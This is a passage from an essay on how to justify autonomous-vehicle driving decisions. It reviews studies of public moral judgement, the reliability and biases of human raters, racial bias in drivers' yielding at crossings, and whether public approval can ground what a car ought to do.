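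Jaques's main objection is that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Someone may think it right to swerve away from a child and hit an elderly person in a single emergency. If every car follows that rule, elderly people face a higher risk wherever there are children, and Jaques imagines them losing access to places like supermarket car parks. The example exaggerates the danger, since cars would rarely have to make this choice, but the rule would be unfair even if the added risk were small. A user who judges one crash at a time has no reason to consider that unfairness. Researchers could instead ask users which rule all cars should follow.

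The philosopher Hubert Etienne rejects the voting approach altogether. In a talk, he calls computational social choice, the field behind the voting system, a great danger for democracies. Rigley (2022) summarises Etienne's paper *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* in a piece with the same title. Etienne objects that the voters were unusually tech-savvy and gave quick reactions instead of reasoned views, and that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He also argues that responsibility breaks down if a machine that is not a moral agent makes moral decisions. Rigley finds Etienne most convincing on the difference between describing what people believe and prescribing what a car should do.

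The Moral Machine's creators accept part of this. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word, and that public preferences need not decide policy. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, agree that ordinary people's intuitions are often uninformed. But they argue that people who dislike a car's ethics will refuse to buy it, so policymakers need to know public opinion whether they want to follow it or change it. They also defend the simple dilemmas as models that make real trade-offs easy to understand.

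This is a good reason to study public opinion, but a weaker reason to let a car act on it directly, as the voting system would. What people say they want from cars in general may not even predict what they will buy. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff found that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good but preferred to ride in cars that protect them. Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the project itself hinders the technology.

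### The German rules and a test in virtual reality

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published the first official guidelines on how AVs should treat such dilemmas. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as most Moral Machine users did. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the users' strongest preferences.

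Of the voting system's 20 types of character, 18 are human, including athletes, executives, homeless people and pregnant women. To comply with Rule 9, the system would have to replace these 18 types with a single count of people. The car could still consider how many people were at risk, but the commission left open whether it may sacrifice a few to save many.

Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, compared the commission's rules with what people do when driving. In their virtual-reality experiment, 189 participants in Germany rode in a car at a constant 36 km/h. When people appeared ahead, participants had four seconds to choose a lane. The screen went black just before the collision.

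| Choice | What participants did | The commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hit one adult or several | Hit the one in 95% of trials | Programming cars to minimise injuries may be justifiable |
| Hit a child or an adult | Spared the child in about 90% | No distinction by age |
| Hit a group on the road or one person on the pavement | Drove onto the pavement in about 90% | Cars must not sacrifice people who did not create the risk |
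| Hit a group or drive into a chasm | Chose the chasm in 52% of trials with two people ahead, and about 70% with five or more | Cars must not be programmed to sacrifice their passengers |

The participants were mostly young, and nobody was in real danger, so the results for self-sacrifice are especially uncertain. But the preferences for saving more lives and for sparing children also appeared in the Moral Machine, where people chose between pictures with no time pressure. So these preferences probably don't come from the format of either study alone.

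The choice about the pavement matters most for the person waiting at the kerb, whom a car could hit if it swerved to avoid people on the road. Jaques points out that if all cars did this, pedestrians would be safer walking in the street. The participants judged each emergency separately, so they had no reason to consider this effect. Bergmann and colleagues think the commission's rule is sensible in practice, but they are troubled that people's behaviour doesn't support it. They recommend adjusting rules and intuitions to each other until the two agree, a process the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

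### Braking, spacing and small risks

A car can usually prevent these dilemmas by driving carefully before anyone is in danger. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 15 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 30 km/h, the car stops after about 9 metres. At 50 km/h, it needs about 21 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. A car that slows down for someone waiting at the kerb avoids having to choose whom to hit. The Moral Machine leaves out the decision to slow down because its dilemmas begin after the brakes have failed.

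Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that many other design choices in AVs matter far more morally than the trolley problem. One is how to share out small risks. If the car passes the waiting pedestrian without stopping, it can give them more room by moving towards oncoming traffic. The following are hypothetical numbers of collisions in ten million passes.

| Position | With the pedestrian | With an oncoming vehicle | Total |
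|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the lane | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Half a metre further from the kerb | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Moving over reduces the total risk but puts the passengers and the people in oncoming vehicles at greater risk. Nobody would notice the difference on a single drive, but over the 16 million encounters a year imagined earlier for Waymo's fleet, moving over would mean about 1.6 fewer collisions with pedestrians and 0.8 more with vehicles.

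Bonnefon and colleagues argue that the public will judge AVs by such statistics. They imagine one car whose accidents kill two pedestrians for every passenger, and another whose accidents kill seven. If each car caused 24 deaths, the first would kill 8 passengers and 16 pedestrians, and the second 3 passengers and 21 pedestrians. Buyers might prefer the second car, and regulators might ban it. Many regulators have already banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because they did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

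The Moral Machine can't show how people would share these risks, since every death in it is certain. Bergmann and colleagues roughly tested this with trials in which one of the people ahead was a kneeling man, whose head was lower and who might therefore suffer worse injuries. Participants spared him over a standing adult 62% of the time. They also spared a child less often when the alternative was the kneeling man (79%) than when it was a standing adult (90%). This suggests that people consider how badly someone may be hurt as well as who they are. But the researchers didn't state the risks, and participants may have spared the kneeling man because he looked helpless.

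Meder and colleagues found a preference for default actions. If it also holds for small risks, a public vote might favour a car that keeps to the centre of its lane, even if moving over would cause fewer collisions.

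## How consistent and independent the raters are

A rater who disapproves of a car driving past a waiting pedestrian may accept the same drive a week later, and another rater may accept it both times. Engineers usually handle such differences by averaging more ratings. This works when the raters' errors are independent, but not when something biases most of them in the same direction.

Researchers need to know whether a person repeats an answer (response stability), whether people agree with each other (inter-rater agreement), and whether their errors cancel out. The first two don't guarantee the third, because raters who repeat their answers and agree with each other can all misjudge the car's distance in the same way.

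### Asking the same person again

Most research on response stability concerns moral choices outside traffic. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, people made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order to make the repeats harder to recognise. A person who picked the same patient eight times out of ten had a stability of 80%, and the lowest possible value was 50%.

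On the three easy choices, the 52 people in the analysis gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on average. On the three controversial ones, the averages were 86%, 86% and 88%, and individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Across both experiments, about 10–18% of answers to controversial choices differed from the person's usual answer. Two answers from the same person differ from each other more often than that. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and answers independently each time, two of their answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

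Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions, and 6–20% of answers changed. People changed their answers more often when each of the two patients had several advantages over the other. Models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5–16% higher for the participants whose answers were least stable, and predicted these people's choices less well over time.

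Ratings on a scale change too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated them 6 to 8 days later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, by 1.9 points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint. The Warwick software, which chose the next car from the latest rating alone, would have treated many of these changes as new instructions.

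Most of these changes don't seem to have been made for good reasons. People who had already changed a rating were more likely to change it again in a third round, but they would probably have kept the new rating if they had thought the matter through. Only about a sixth of the changes came from participants who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind.

None of these experiments tested ratings of driving. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a retest. In a moving simulator, 32 people rode through the same scene in a calm and a more dynamic driving style, with and without a pedestrian crossing. They experienced each of the four drives twice, turning a knob throughout to show how comfortable they felt.

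Before the repeats, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant then felt that an identical drive was more aggressive than before. All but one participant had correctly identified the first two drives, which had no pedestrian, as calm or dynamic, but seven got the style wrong when those drives were repeated. Because of the warning, this wasn't a clean test of whether ratings are stable, but it suggests that the same trajectory can feel different after a single sentence from the experimenter.

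The Warwick experiment could provide another rough test, because every student met the plain-reward agent at the start of each of the five blocks. The drives weren't identical, though, since the student also moved.

### How far raters agree

Raters' agreement varies greatly with the task. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things people rate. The rest comes from some raters being stricter than others and from noise.

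In *Validation of Brief Screening Tools to Identify Impaired Driving Among Older Adults*, occupational therapists rated human drivers' safety on a 50-minute road test using a standard protocol, and the intraclass correlation was 0.94. In *See2Refine* (2026), participants rated signals that a car gave with a pair of eyes or a light bar, and the correlations were only 0.131 and 0.087.

Agreement on other driving judgements falls between these extremes. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, raters scored 45 videos of drivers taking over from an automated car. Their average weighted kappa was 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people judged automatic emergency braking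 from overhead replays, and all three gave the same rating in over two-thirds of cases.

A protocol that tells raters which faults to look for probably helps them agree. But the intraclass correlation also rises when the things people rate differ more. Older drivers range from safe to dangerous, while the designs in *See2Refine* may have been similar.

Averaging can make up for low agreement. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) gives a formula for the reliability of the average of k raters:

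reliability = D / [D + (R + E)/k]

D is the variance from real differences between drives, R is the variance from differences in how strict raters are, and E is the remaining noise. If 0.131 is the reliability of one rater, the average of 20 raters has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of 60 has a reliability of 0.90. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent.

Stability and agreement together show whether a vote was close because people were undecided or because they disagreed with each other. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney choices, people picked one patient 52.9% of the time. Most of them had fairly firm but conflicting views, since their average stability on that choice was 86%, whereas people who answered 20 times at random would average about 59%.

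The median rater in Motional's results matched the crowd's verdict 84.1% of the time, but without repeated questions, we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

### When errors cancel out

Suppose that raters watch the car approach the crossing and judge whether it could have stopped if the pedestrian had stepped out. This question has a right answer, which engineers can calculate from the car's speed and distance. If 101 raters judge independently, and each is right with probability p, then

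probability that the majority is right = Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs from k = 51 to 101, and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from 101. This is an application of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

| Independent raters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
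|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A group of raters can be much more or much less accurate than its individual members. If the camera makes the car look further away than it is, most raters may think it had room to stop when it didn't, and adding raters then makes a wrong majority verdict almost certain.

The theorem also requires independent errors. Suppose instead that each rating on a seven-point scale is the sum of three parts:

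rating = true value + shared error + individual error

The shared error is the same for everyone who watches a clip, for instance because a tree hides the pedestrian. If a single rating has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n ratings has

variance = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. With a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points and a correlation of only 0.1, the average has these typical errors.

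| Raters | Typical error if independent | Typical error if ρ = 0.1 | Equivalent number of independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 9.9 |

A thousand of these raters are worth less than ten independent ones.

Majority votes have a similar limit. Suppose the view is misleading in one clip out of five, and each rater is right 30% of the time on those clips and 61.25% of the time on the others, which still averages 55%. The majority of 101 raters is then right about 79% of the time instead of 84%. Adding more raters can't raise this above 80%, because the majority is nearly always wrong about the misleading clips.

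Those errors vary between clips. But if raters are biased in the same direction on every clip, all the averages shift, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Raters' stake in the outcome, their attitude to machines and other people's opinions can all cause this bias.

### The rater's own stake

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven experiments with pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. Participants imagined being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and chose whom the car should kill. In the first experiment, they chose between one pedestrian and one passenger, and the analysis included 609 people. Among those in the passenger's role, 32% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 23% in the pedestrian's role and 31% of observers.

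In the last experiment, 128 people in a Danish laboratory judged 28 dilemmas in each of the three roles. When they had up to a minute per dilemma, they sacrificed the pedestrians in 58% of cases as passengers, 50% as observers and 43% as pedestrians. At those rates, if a panel had only passengers and pedestrians, the majority of its judgements would favour the passengers only if they made up more than about 47% of the raters.

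Observers aren't necessarily neutral. In the online experiments, their choices were close to the passengers', and Frank and colleagues suggest this is because most participants often travelled by car. Motional's raters were experienced drivers, so they too may have favoured the perspective of people in the car.

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) tested whether the difference disappears when many lives are at stake. They randomly assigned 1,390 people in four experiments to the same three roles. Two experiments set one passenger against up to ten pedestrians, and the other two set one pedestrian against up to ten passengers. The last two columns show the size of the difference between the pedestrian and passenger roles, on a scale where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 is medium.

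| Participants | Average age | Larger group | Difference at one against one | Difference at one against ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325, campus and online adverts | 24 | Pedestrians | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 365, online panel | 49 | Pedestrians | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 312, campus and online adverts | 25 | Passengers | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 388, online panel | 48 | Passengers | 0.13 | 0.12 |

People in every role became more willing to save the larger group. Most of those in the passenger's role even said they would sacrifice themselves to save several pedestrians. A fifth experiment, which used a questioning method that hides individual answers, found no sign that they said this only to look good. But the difference between the roles hardly changed in the older panels, while it more than halved in the younger samples.

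Whether a rater's stake in how the car drives counts as a bias depends on the question. Pedestrians' position makes their answers useful when researchers ask how safe they felt, but it can distort their answers when researchers ask what a fair car would do. For both questions, researchers should decide how many passengers and pedestrians to ask rather than accept whoever signs up.

### Double standards for machines

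People may also judge an AV more harshly than a human who does the same thing. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, showed 360 people crashes in which either a human driver or an AV had killed the person in the vehicle or one or more pedestrians. Participants rated each action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). The human driver's actions averaged 3.64 and the AV's 3.18.

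The researchers repeated the experiment with 755 people and added an AV controlled by a driving system called "Alina". The human driver averaged 3.39, Alina 3.11 and the unnamed AV 2.86. Naming the system closed about half the gap, although the car's actions were the same.

How much harm this bias does depends on how engineers use the ratings. If every AV loses half a point, the comparison between two AV drives doesn't change. But if the cut-off were 3.5, the middle of the scale, the average human driver in the first experiment would pass and the AV would fail for the same actions. Engineers would also get misleading results if they trained a car on a mixture of human and AV drives and told the raters which was which.

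The bias would be more serious if it were larger for some actions than others. The first experiment suggested it was, with a gap of 0.65 points when the person in the vehicle died and 0.26 when pedestrians died. The larger second experiment found no such difference, so a roughly constant penalty is more likely. However, raters watching drives through an ordinary crossing would see no deaths, and the penalty there could be different.

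### Following other raters

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether people's choices depend on what others have chosen. They asked 200 people to program a car that could either hit a wall, with a 90% risk of serious injury to its driver, or hit five pedestrians. The risk to the pedestrians was 10%, 50% or 90%.

Before each choice, participants saw what percentage of people had supposedly chosen the wall in earlier studies. One group saw 55%, 70% or 85%, depending on the risk to pedestrians, and the other saw 5%, 20% or 35%. After each choice, they also saw the decisions of three other "drivers" simulated by a computer script.

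People were significantly more likely to choose the wall when others seemed to choose it. *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common?* (Blumenthal, 2021), the University of Southern California's account of the study, reports a rise from 30% to 50%. Gratch told the university that people behave worse around selfish peers and better around caring ones. The experiment had no group without information about others, so it can't show how much of the difference came from each effect.

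Even modest conformity makes a crowd less accurate. Suppose each of 101 raters would be right 55% of the time alone, but 20% of the time adopts the majority verdict of 11 equally accurate earlier raters. That verdict is wrong 37% of the time. When it is, each later rater is right only 44% of the time, and the later majority is usually wrong too. Overall, the majority of the 101 raters is right about 67% of the time, compared with 84% if they judged independently.

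This is a reason to hide the running total and other people's comments until everyone has answered. Krupka and Weber's method also keeps answers private, but it pays raters to predict the most common answer. If most raters wrongly believe that their neighbours don't mind when a car drives on, that method will record the mistaken belief as the norm.

### Improving noisy ratings

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions at different times when much depends on the answer. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95% of the time. Repeating questions this way is useful for a car that follows one passenger's preferences.

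For a shared norm, it's usually better to ask more people. Suppose n people each answer m times. If T is the variance of their lasting views and W the variance of one person's answers from day to day, then

variance of the average = T/n + W/(n × m)

If the total number of answers, n × m, is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first is smallest when every answer comes from a different person. Researchers could ask most people once and repeat the questions with a smaller group to measure W. Dropout makes W harder to measure. Of the 1,410 people who took part in Keswani and colleagues' larger kidney study, only 132 passed the attention checks and completed all five sessions, and those 132 may have been unusually careful.

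Researchers can also model each rater. The simplest way is to put everyone's ratings on a common scale, for instance by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. The takeover-readiness study found that normalising scores reduced the differences between strict and lenient raters but kept the trend in the ratings. Normalising can mislead if one person happened to see the worst drives, and it can't remove a bias that everyone shares.

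People's inconsistency also limits more detailed models, which estimate what each person cares about. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment, models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed on 79.6% of possible choices, hardly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Models of an imaginary person who always followed the same rules agreed on 88.6%, so limited data explain only part of the disagreement between sessions.

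Removing raters who seem unreliable risks discarding valid judgments. In the takeover study, one rater missed some of the drivers' errors, which is a good reason to give that person's scores less weight. But a rater who often disagrees with the others may be a wheelchair user who sees a problem the others missed. Asking raters questions with known answers, such as whether the car in a clip crossed a line, can help distinguish inattention from real disagreement.

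Engineers can keep the full spread of answers as well as the average. If half the raters give slowing down a 1 and half give it a 7, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had given it a 4. A car given only the average can't treat these cases differently, and averaging can leave a minority with less influence than its share of the raters would suggest. With the full spread, engineers could require, for example, that at least three-quarters of pedestrians and three-quarters of passengers find an action acceptable.

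Raters can easily be given more time, since engineers program a car long before it reaches a crossing, and more time can change their answers a lot. In Frank and colleagues' first experiment, 21.5% of people with five seconds to answer chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with thirty seconds. The researchers had excluded about a quarter of the participants, for answering too slowly in the five-second group or too quickly in the thirty-second group, which may have exaggerated the difference. They excluded nobody from the laboratory experiment, where the effect was smaller.

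More time doesn't necessarily make answers more stable. When Boerstler and colleagues gave people controversial choices, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual view. In one case, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 on the others. They were probably struggling with a close decision rather than rushing.

When raters' errors are correlated, increasing variety helps more than adding raters. If the correlation between raters falls from 0.1 to 0.05, a large crowd can be as informative as 20 independent raters at most, rather than 10. Researchers can try to lower the correlation by recruiting people who travel in different ways and by showing the same drive from several viewpoints. They can also use more than one medium, since the ethicists' preference for lawful drivers reversed between text and video.

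Sadigh and colleagues chose their questions by active learning, which is vulnerable to raters whose answers are unstable. This method tends to select questions about options that a person values almost equally, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were least stable on such questions.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose preferences changed, whose answers were noisy, or who decided in a way the software's model couldn't represent. With few features and limited noise, active learning, which uses earlier answers to choose new questions, usually still beat random questions. With many features and preferences that changed drastically, it did no better and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its questions using answers that no longer applied. It also lost its advantage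 when the model was badly wrong, for instance when the software added up weighted features but the person followed a series of if-then rules.

A person might well judge a crossing by rules such as stopping for a child and slowing down for anyone else. Researchers who use active learning can mix in some random questions and repeat a few of them to help reveal a wrong model or a rater's change of mind before the car learns from it.

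## Whether approval by raters can justify a driving decision

Suppose researchers solved all these problems, so that raters always repeated their answers, never copied each other and were never misled by a camera angle. The ratings would then show exactly what people think of a car that drives past the waiting pedestrian. Engineers who trained a car on them would be relying on an argument like this:

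1. The ratings show what people find acceptable.
2. On shared roads, a car ought to do what people find acceptable.
3. So the car ought to follow the ratings.

Perfect ratings guarantee the first premise. The second is a moral claim, and collecting a million more ratings would do nothing to support it.

### The gap between approval and "ought"

Facts alone don't settle what anyone ought to do, a problem philosophers call the is-ought gap. Bergmann and colleagues accept that this gap applies to their own crash experiment. In their view, an experiment can show which moral theory comes closest to people's intuitions, but the moral conclusion has to come from the theory. They also distinguish behaviour that people would accept from behaviour that people should accept because it is morally justified, whereas the second premise equates the two.

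Raters can approve of driving decisions that are seriously wrong. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, cite studies of trolley dilemmas in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. Even if ratings measured public opinion perfectly and showed that most people wanted cars to protect their own ethnic group first, engineers would have no good reason to build such a car. Surveying more people doesn't solve this problem, because whole societies have shared views that people now regard as prejudice.

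### Conventions and harm

The second premise is more plausible for norms that are conventions. The philosopher David Lewis described a convention in 1969 as a solution to a problem in which people mainly need to match each other's behaviour, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. Some behaviour at the crossing is conventional in this sense.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian steps out |
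|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | Both lose time | Pedestrian crosses safely |
| **Car drives on** | Car passes safely | Collision |

When a pedestrian wants to cross, things go well if the car stops and the pedestrian crosses, or if the car drives on and the pedestrian waits. Both outcomes depend on the car and the pedestrian acting on the same prediction about who will go first. If nearly everyone in a town approves of stopping and expects it, pedestrians will step out more readily, and driving on becomes more dangerous. Approval then helps make stopping the right decision, because it changes how pedestrians behave.

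One way to test whether approval can justify a driving decision is to imagine that everyone approved of the opposite. If a whole country preferred to drive on the left, driving on the left would be fine there. If everyone agreed that pedestrians should wait for a gap, a car that went ahead of them on a quiet road with a clear view would do them little or no wrong. But if everyone approved of passing a child at 50 km/h with 20 centimetres to spare, the child would be in just as much danger, because approval doesn't shorten the car's braking distance.

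So the second premise is fairly sound for courtesy but fails for harm. Even for courtesy it needs a limit, because a convention that pedestrians always wait puts all the delay on people who walk, and conventions can also favour some pedestrians over others.

### Drivers who stop less often for Black pedestrians

In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) tested whether drivers yield differently to Black and White pedestrians at a marked crossing without signals in downtown Portland, Oregon. Three Black and three White men, trained to behave the same way, made 88 crossings while observers counted the cars that passed before one stopped. Twice as many cars passed the Black men as the White men, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

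*Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) added female pedestrians and studied another Portland crossing before and after the city marked it with stripes, signs and a stop line. Oregon law required drivers to yield there even before it was marked. Before the change, hardly any drivers stopped, and the pedestrian's race and gender made little difference. Afterwards, drivers stopped much more often, but less often for Black pedestrians than for white pedestrians, and less often for men than for women. They also stopped closer to Black pedestrians. The drivers' race and gender did not affect this pattern.

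Kahn and colleagues suggest that drivers treat yielding as a courtesy, which can let bias affect whether they yield. The researchers acknowledge in the Association for Psychological Science's *Racial Bias Extends to the Crosswalk* that the field experiments can't show where the bias comes from.

A Las Vegas study with one Black and one White woman as pedestrians had more mixed results. At a crossing in a high-income area, drivers yielded to the Black woman 55% of the time when she waited at the kerb and to the White woman 47% of the time, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, which published the findings. But *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* reports that significantly more cars drove through while the Black woman was in the road than while the White woman was. The size and even the direction of the bias may vary with the place and with whether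 the pedestrian is waiting or already crossing.

A car that imitated the Portland drivers could learn to discriminate without any label for race, since the camera images contain enough information. Ratings could repeat the bias too. If raters are slightly less troubled when a car leaves a Black pedestrian waiting, their answers might lead, with the hypothetical rewards used earlier, to a weight w on unease of 1.6 for White pedestrians and 1.4 for Black ones.

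| Pedestrian | Reward for stopping | Reward for slowing down | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (w = 1.6) | −6 | −6.2 | Stops |
| Black (w = 1.4) | −6 | −5.8 | Slows down |

Human drivers with a slight bias stop somewhat less often for Black pedestrians. This car would stop for every White pedestrian and no Black pedestrians, because it always takes the action with the highest reward.

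Even unbiased raters could miss discrimination. A clip of one car driving past one Black pedestrian without stopping looks like ordinary impatience, and only a comparison of many crossings reveals the pattern. Black pedestrians may notice it sooner. In three focus groups that Kahn and colleagues held, Black participants said that drivers treated them differently, by not stopping or by intruding on their space in the crosswalk, and that this made walking more stressful. An average over all raters would hide such complaints if most raters were White.

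Researchers can test for the bias directly by simulating one drive twice, changing only the pedestrian's skin colour, and showing each version to a different random group of raters. If the ratings differ, the raters are biased. Researchers can also test the trained car, as Goddard and colleagues tested drivers. They would need about 390 crossings with each group of pedestrians to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the stopping rate from 60% to 50%. That many crossings would be a lot to stage on a street, but they are easy to simulate.

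Raters might also reject the general rule that their own answers imply. Few would say that cars should stop less readily for Black people. Their ratings would then conflict with their stated views, and engineers couldn't use approval alone to decide which to follow. They could decide by the principle that people deserve equal treatment, but that principle doesn't come from the ratings.

### Whose approval?

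The second premise refers to what "people" find acceptable, without specifying which people.

Buyers have the most direct influence on a carmaker. But the research on crash dilemmas found that people who approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers still want protective ones for themselves. A survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite measured willingness to buy on a scale from 1 to 100. It was 50 for a car that protected buyers and their families and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. If each buyer chose how their car behaved, everyone could end up on roads that nobody wanted. Similarly, at the crossing, each buyer might prefer a car that never stops for pedestrians, then wait longer whenever they are on foot. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the law has to set the standard.

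Unlike passengers, pedestrians haven't agreed to the ride, and a collision would hurt them most. These are good reasons to give their objections extra weight where safety is at stake, but weaker reasons to let them decide how hard a car brakes when nobody is in front of it.

Residents have interests that no clip of a drive can show. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) warns that driverless cars could delay buses or add pollution outside schools, and notes that the vehicles on trial there are not accessible to wheelchair users. The British government decides whether companies may test AVs in London, and the city's transport authority, Transport for London, has no say. But a commercial passenger service needs the authority's consent, and the committee wants the authority to take over licensing these services entirely.

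Experts know more about braking and moral theory, but they are few and unlike most road users. Savulescu and colleagues point out that the wording of a question can sway philosophers too, and warn against replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

The choice of raters can change the answer even to a simple question. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held separate workshops for drivers and non-drivers in a British city, a town and a rural area. Most of the drivers thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in the city did. Official casualty figures mainly reinforced what people already believed. Engineers who rely on ratings therefore need a justification for the choice of raters.

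### Approval as a source of legitimacy

A defender of ratings can concede all this and still argue that approval matters. When reasonable people disagree about who should wait at a crossing, the people who live with the decision should have a part in making it. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a liberal democracy a policy's legitimacy depends on the public helping to shape it. An unpopular law can be legitimate if the public took part in making it. But when policymakers are still choosing between policies, public preference for one counts in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

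This reply gives up the claim that approval makes a decision right, since a legitimate decision can still be a mistake. It also sets conditions for legitimacy that company ratings rarely meet. A panel of paid online workers has no mandate, its members often don't know what their answers will be used for, and pedestrians can't vote to remove it.

The public may also prefer to leave the decision to someone else. After the British workshops, 84 people chose the kind of evidence they would trust most to show that an AV was safe. The most common choices were independent certification or audits (35 people) and figures on real-world safety (16). Only 6 chose personal or public experience from trials, such as user feedback. Participants also wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set the safety standard. If public approval decides how a car should drive, it should also decide who judges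 the driving, and these results suggest that the public would not choose raters, though the sample was small and not representative.

### Approval as evidence

Savulescu and colleagues also defend a different role for public opinion, as evidence that policymakers test against moral principles. They reject the view of the philosopher John Harris, who called the Moral Machine work "useless". No moral theory has universal support, they argue, and the theories themselves rely on intuitions about cases, so there is no reason to count only philosophers' intuitions. Their method, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, adapts Rawls's idea from one person's reasoning to public policy:

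1. **Collect judgements.** Researchers survey the public on a large scale.
2. **Screen them.** Researchers check that the answers don't depend on mood, wording or the order of the questions, that participants understood the issue and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they compare what people say with what people do.
3. **Deliberate in public.** Citizens' juries or assemblies discuss the judgements, which can bring out the values behind them.
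4. **Test against theories.** Policymakers and experts ask how many serious moral theories support each judgement.
5. **Recommend a policy.** A judgement gains weight if it is widespread and several theories support it. If most reasonable theories reject it, the policymakers drop it, however popular it is.

Savulescu and colleagues use three main theories. A Kantian holds that everyone has equal dignity and that nobody's rights may be sacrificed for others' benefit. A utilitarian wants the greatest total well-being. A contractualist chooses the rule that people would accept if they didn't know which person in the situation they would be.

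Their examples are crash dilemmas, but the fourth step can also apply to the decision whether to stop for a pedestrian at the kerb. Suppose, as before, that stopping delays each person in the vehicle by six seconds and saves the pedestrian ten.

| Widespread judgement | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car with one passenger should stop | Yes, if it stops for everyone alike | Yes, since 10 seconds is more than 6 | Yes, since being the pedestrian is as likely and costs more |
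| A car may stop less readily for Black pedestrians | No | No | No |
| A bus with 60 passengers may go first | Unclear | Yes, since 360 seconds is more than 10 | Probably, since the chooser would most likely be on the bus |

The first judgement should be accepted, but the second should be rejected even if every rater holds it. The third is harder because some theories support it and others reject it, and Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready method for handling popular judgements of this kind.

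The screening also involves moral judgement. Researchers who discard answers that depend on a pedestrian's skin colour have already decided, rightly, that skin colour is morally irrelevant, and they didn't learn this from the survey.

Savulescu and colleagues are also rather generous to the Moral Machine. They accept that its users were self-selected, but consider the main preferences it found robust because answers hardly varied with age, education, income or politics. People who play such a game could still have different preferences from people who don't.

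Still, this is the best case for using ratings in a moral argument. It explains why a rating can help justify a driving decision without being enough to justify it, and it gives engineers a reason to ignore some reliable ratings.

### Combining lay and expert judgement

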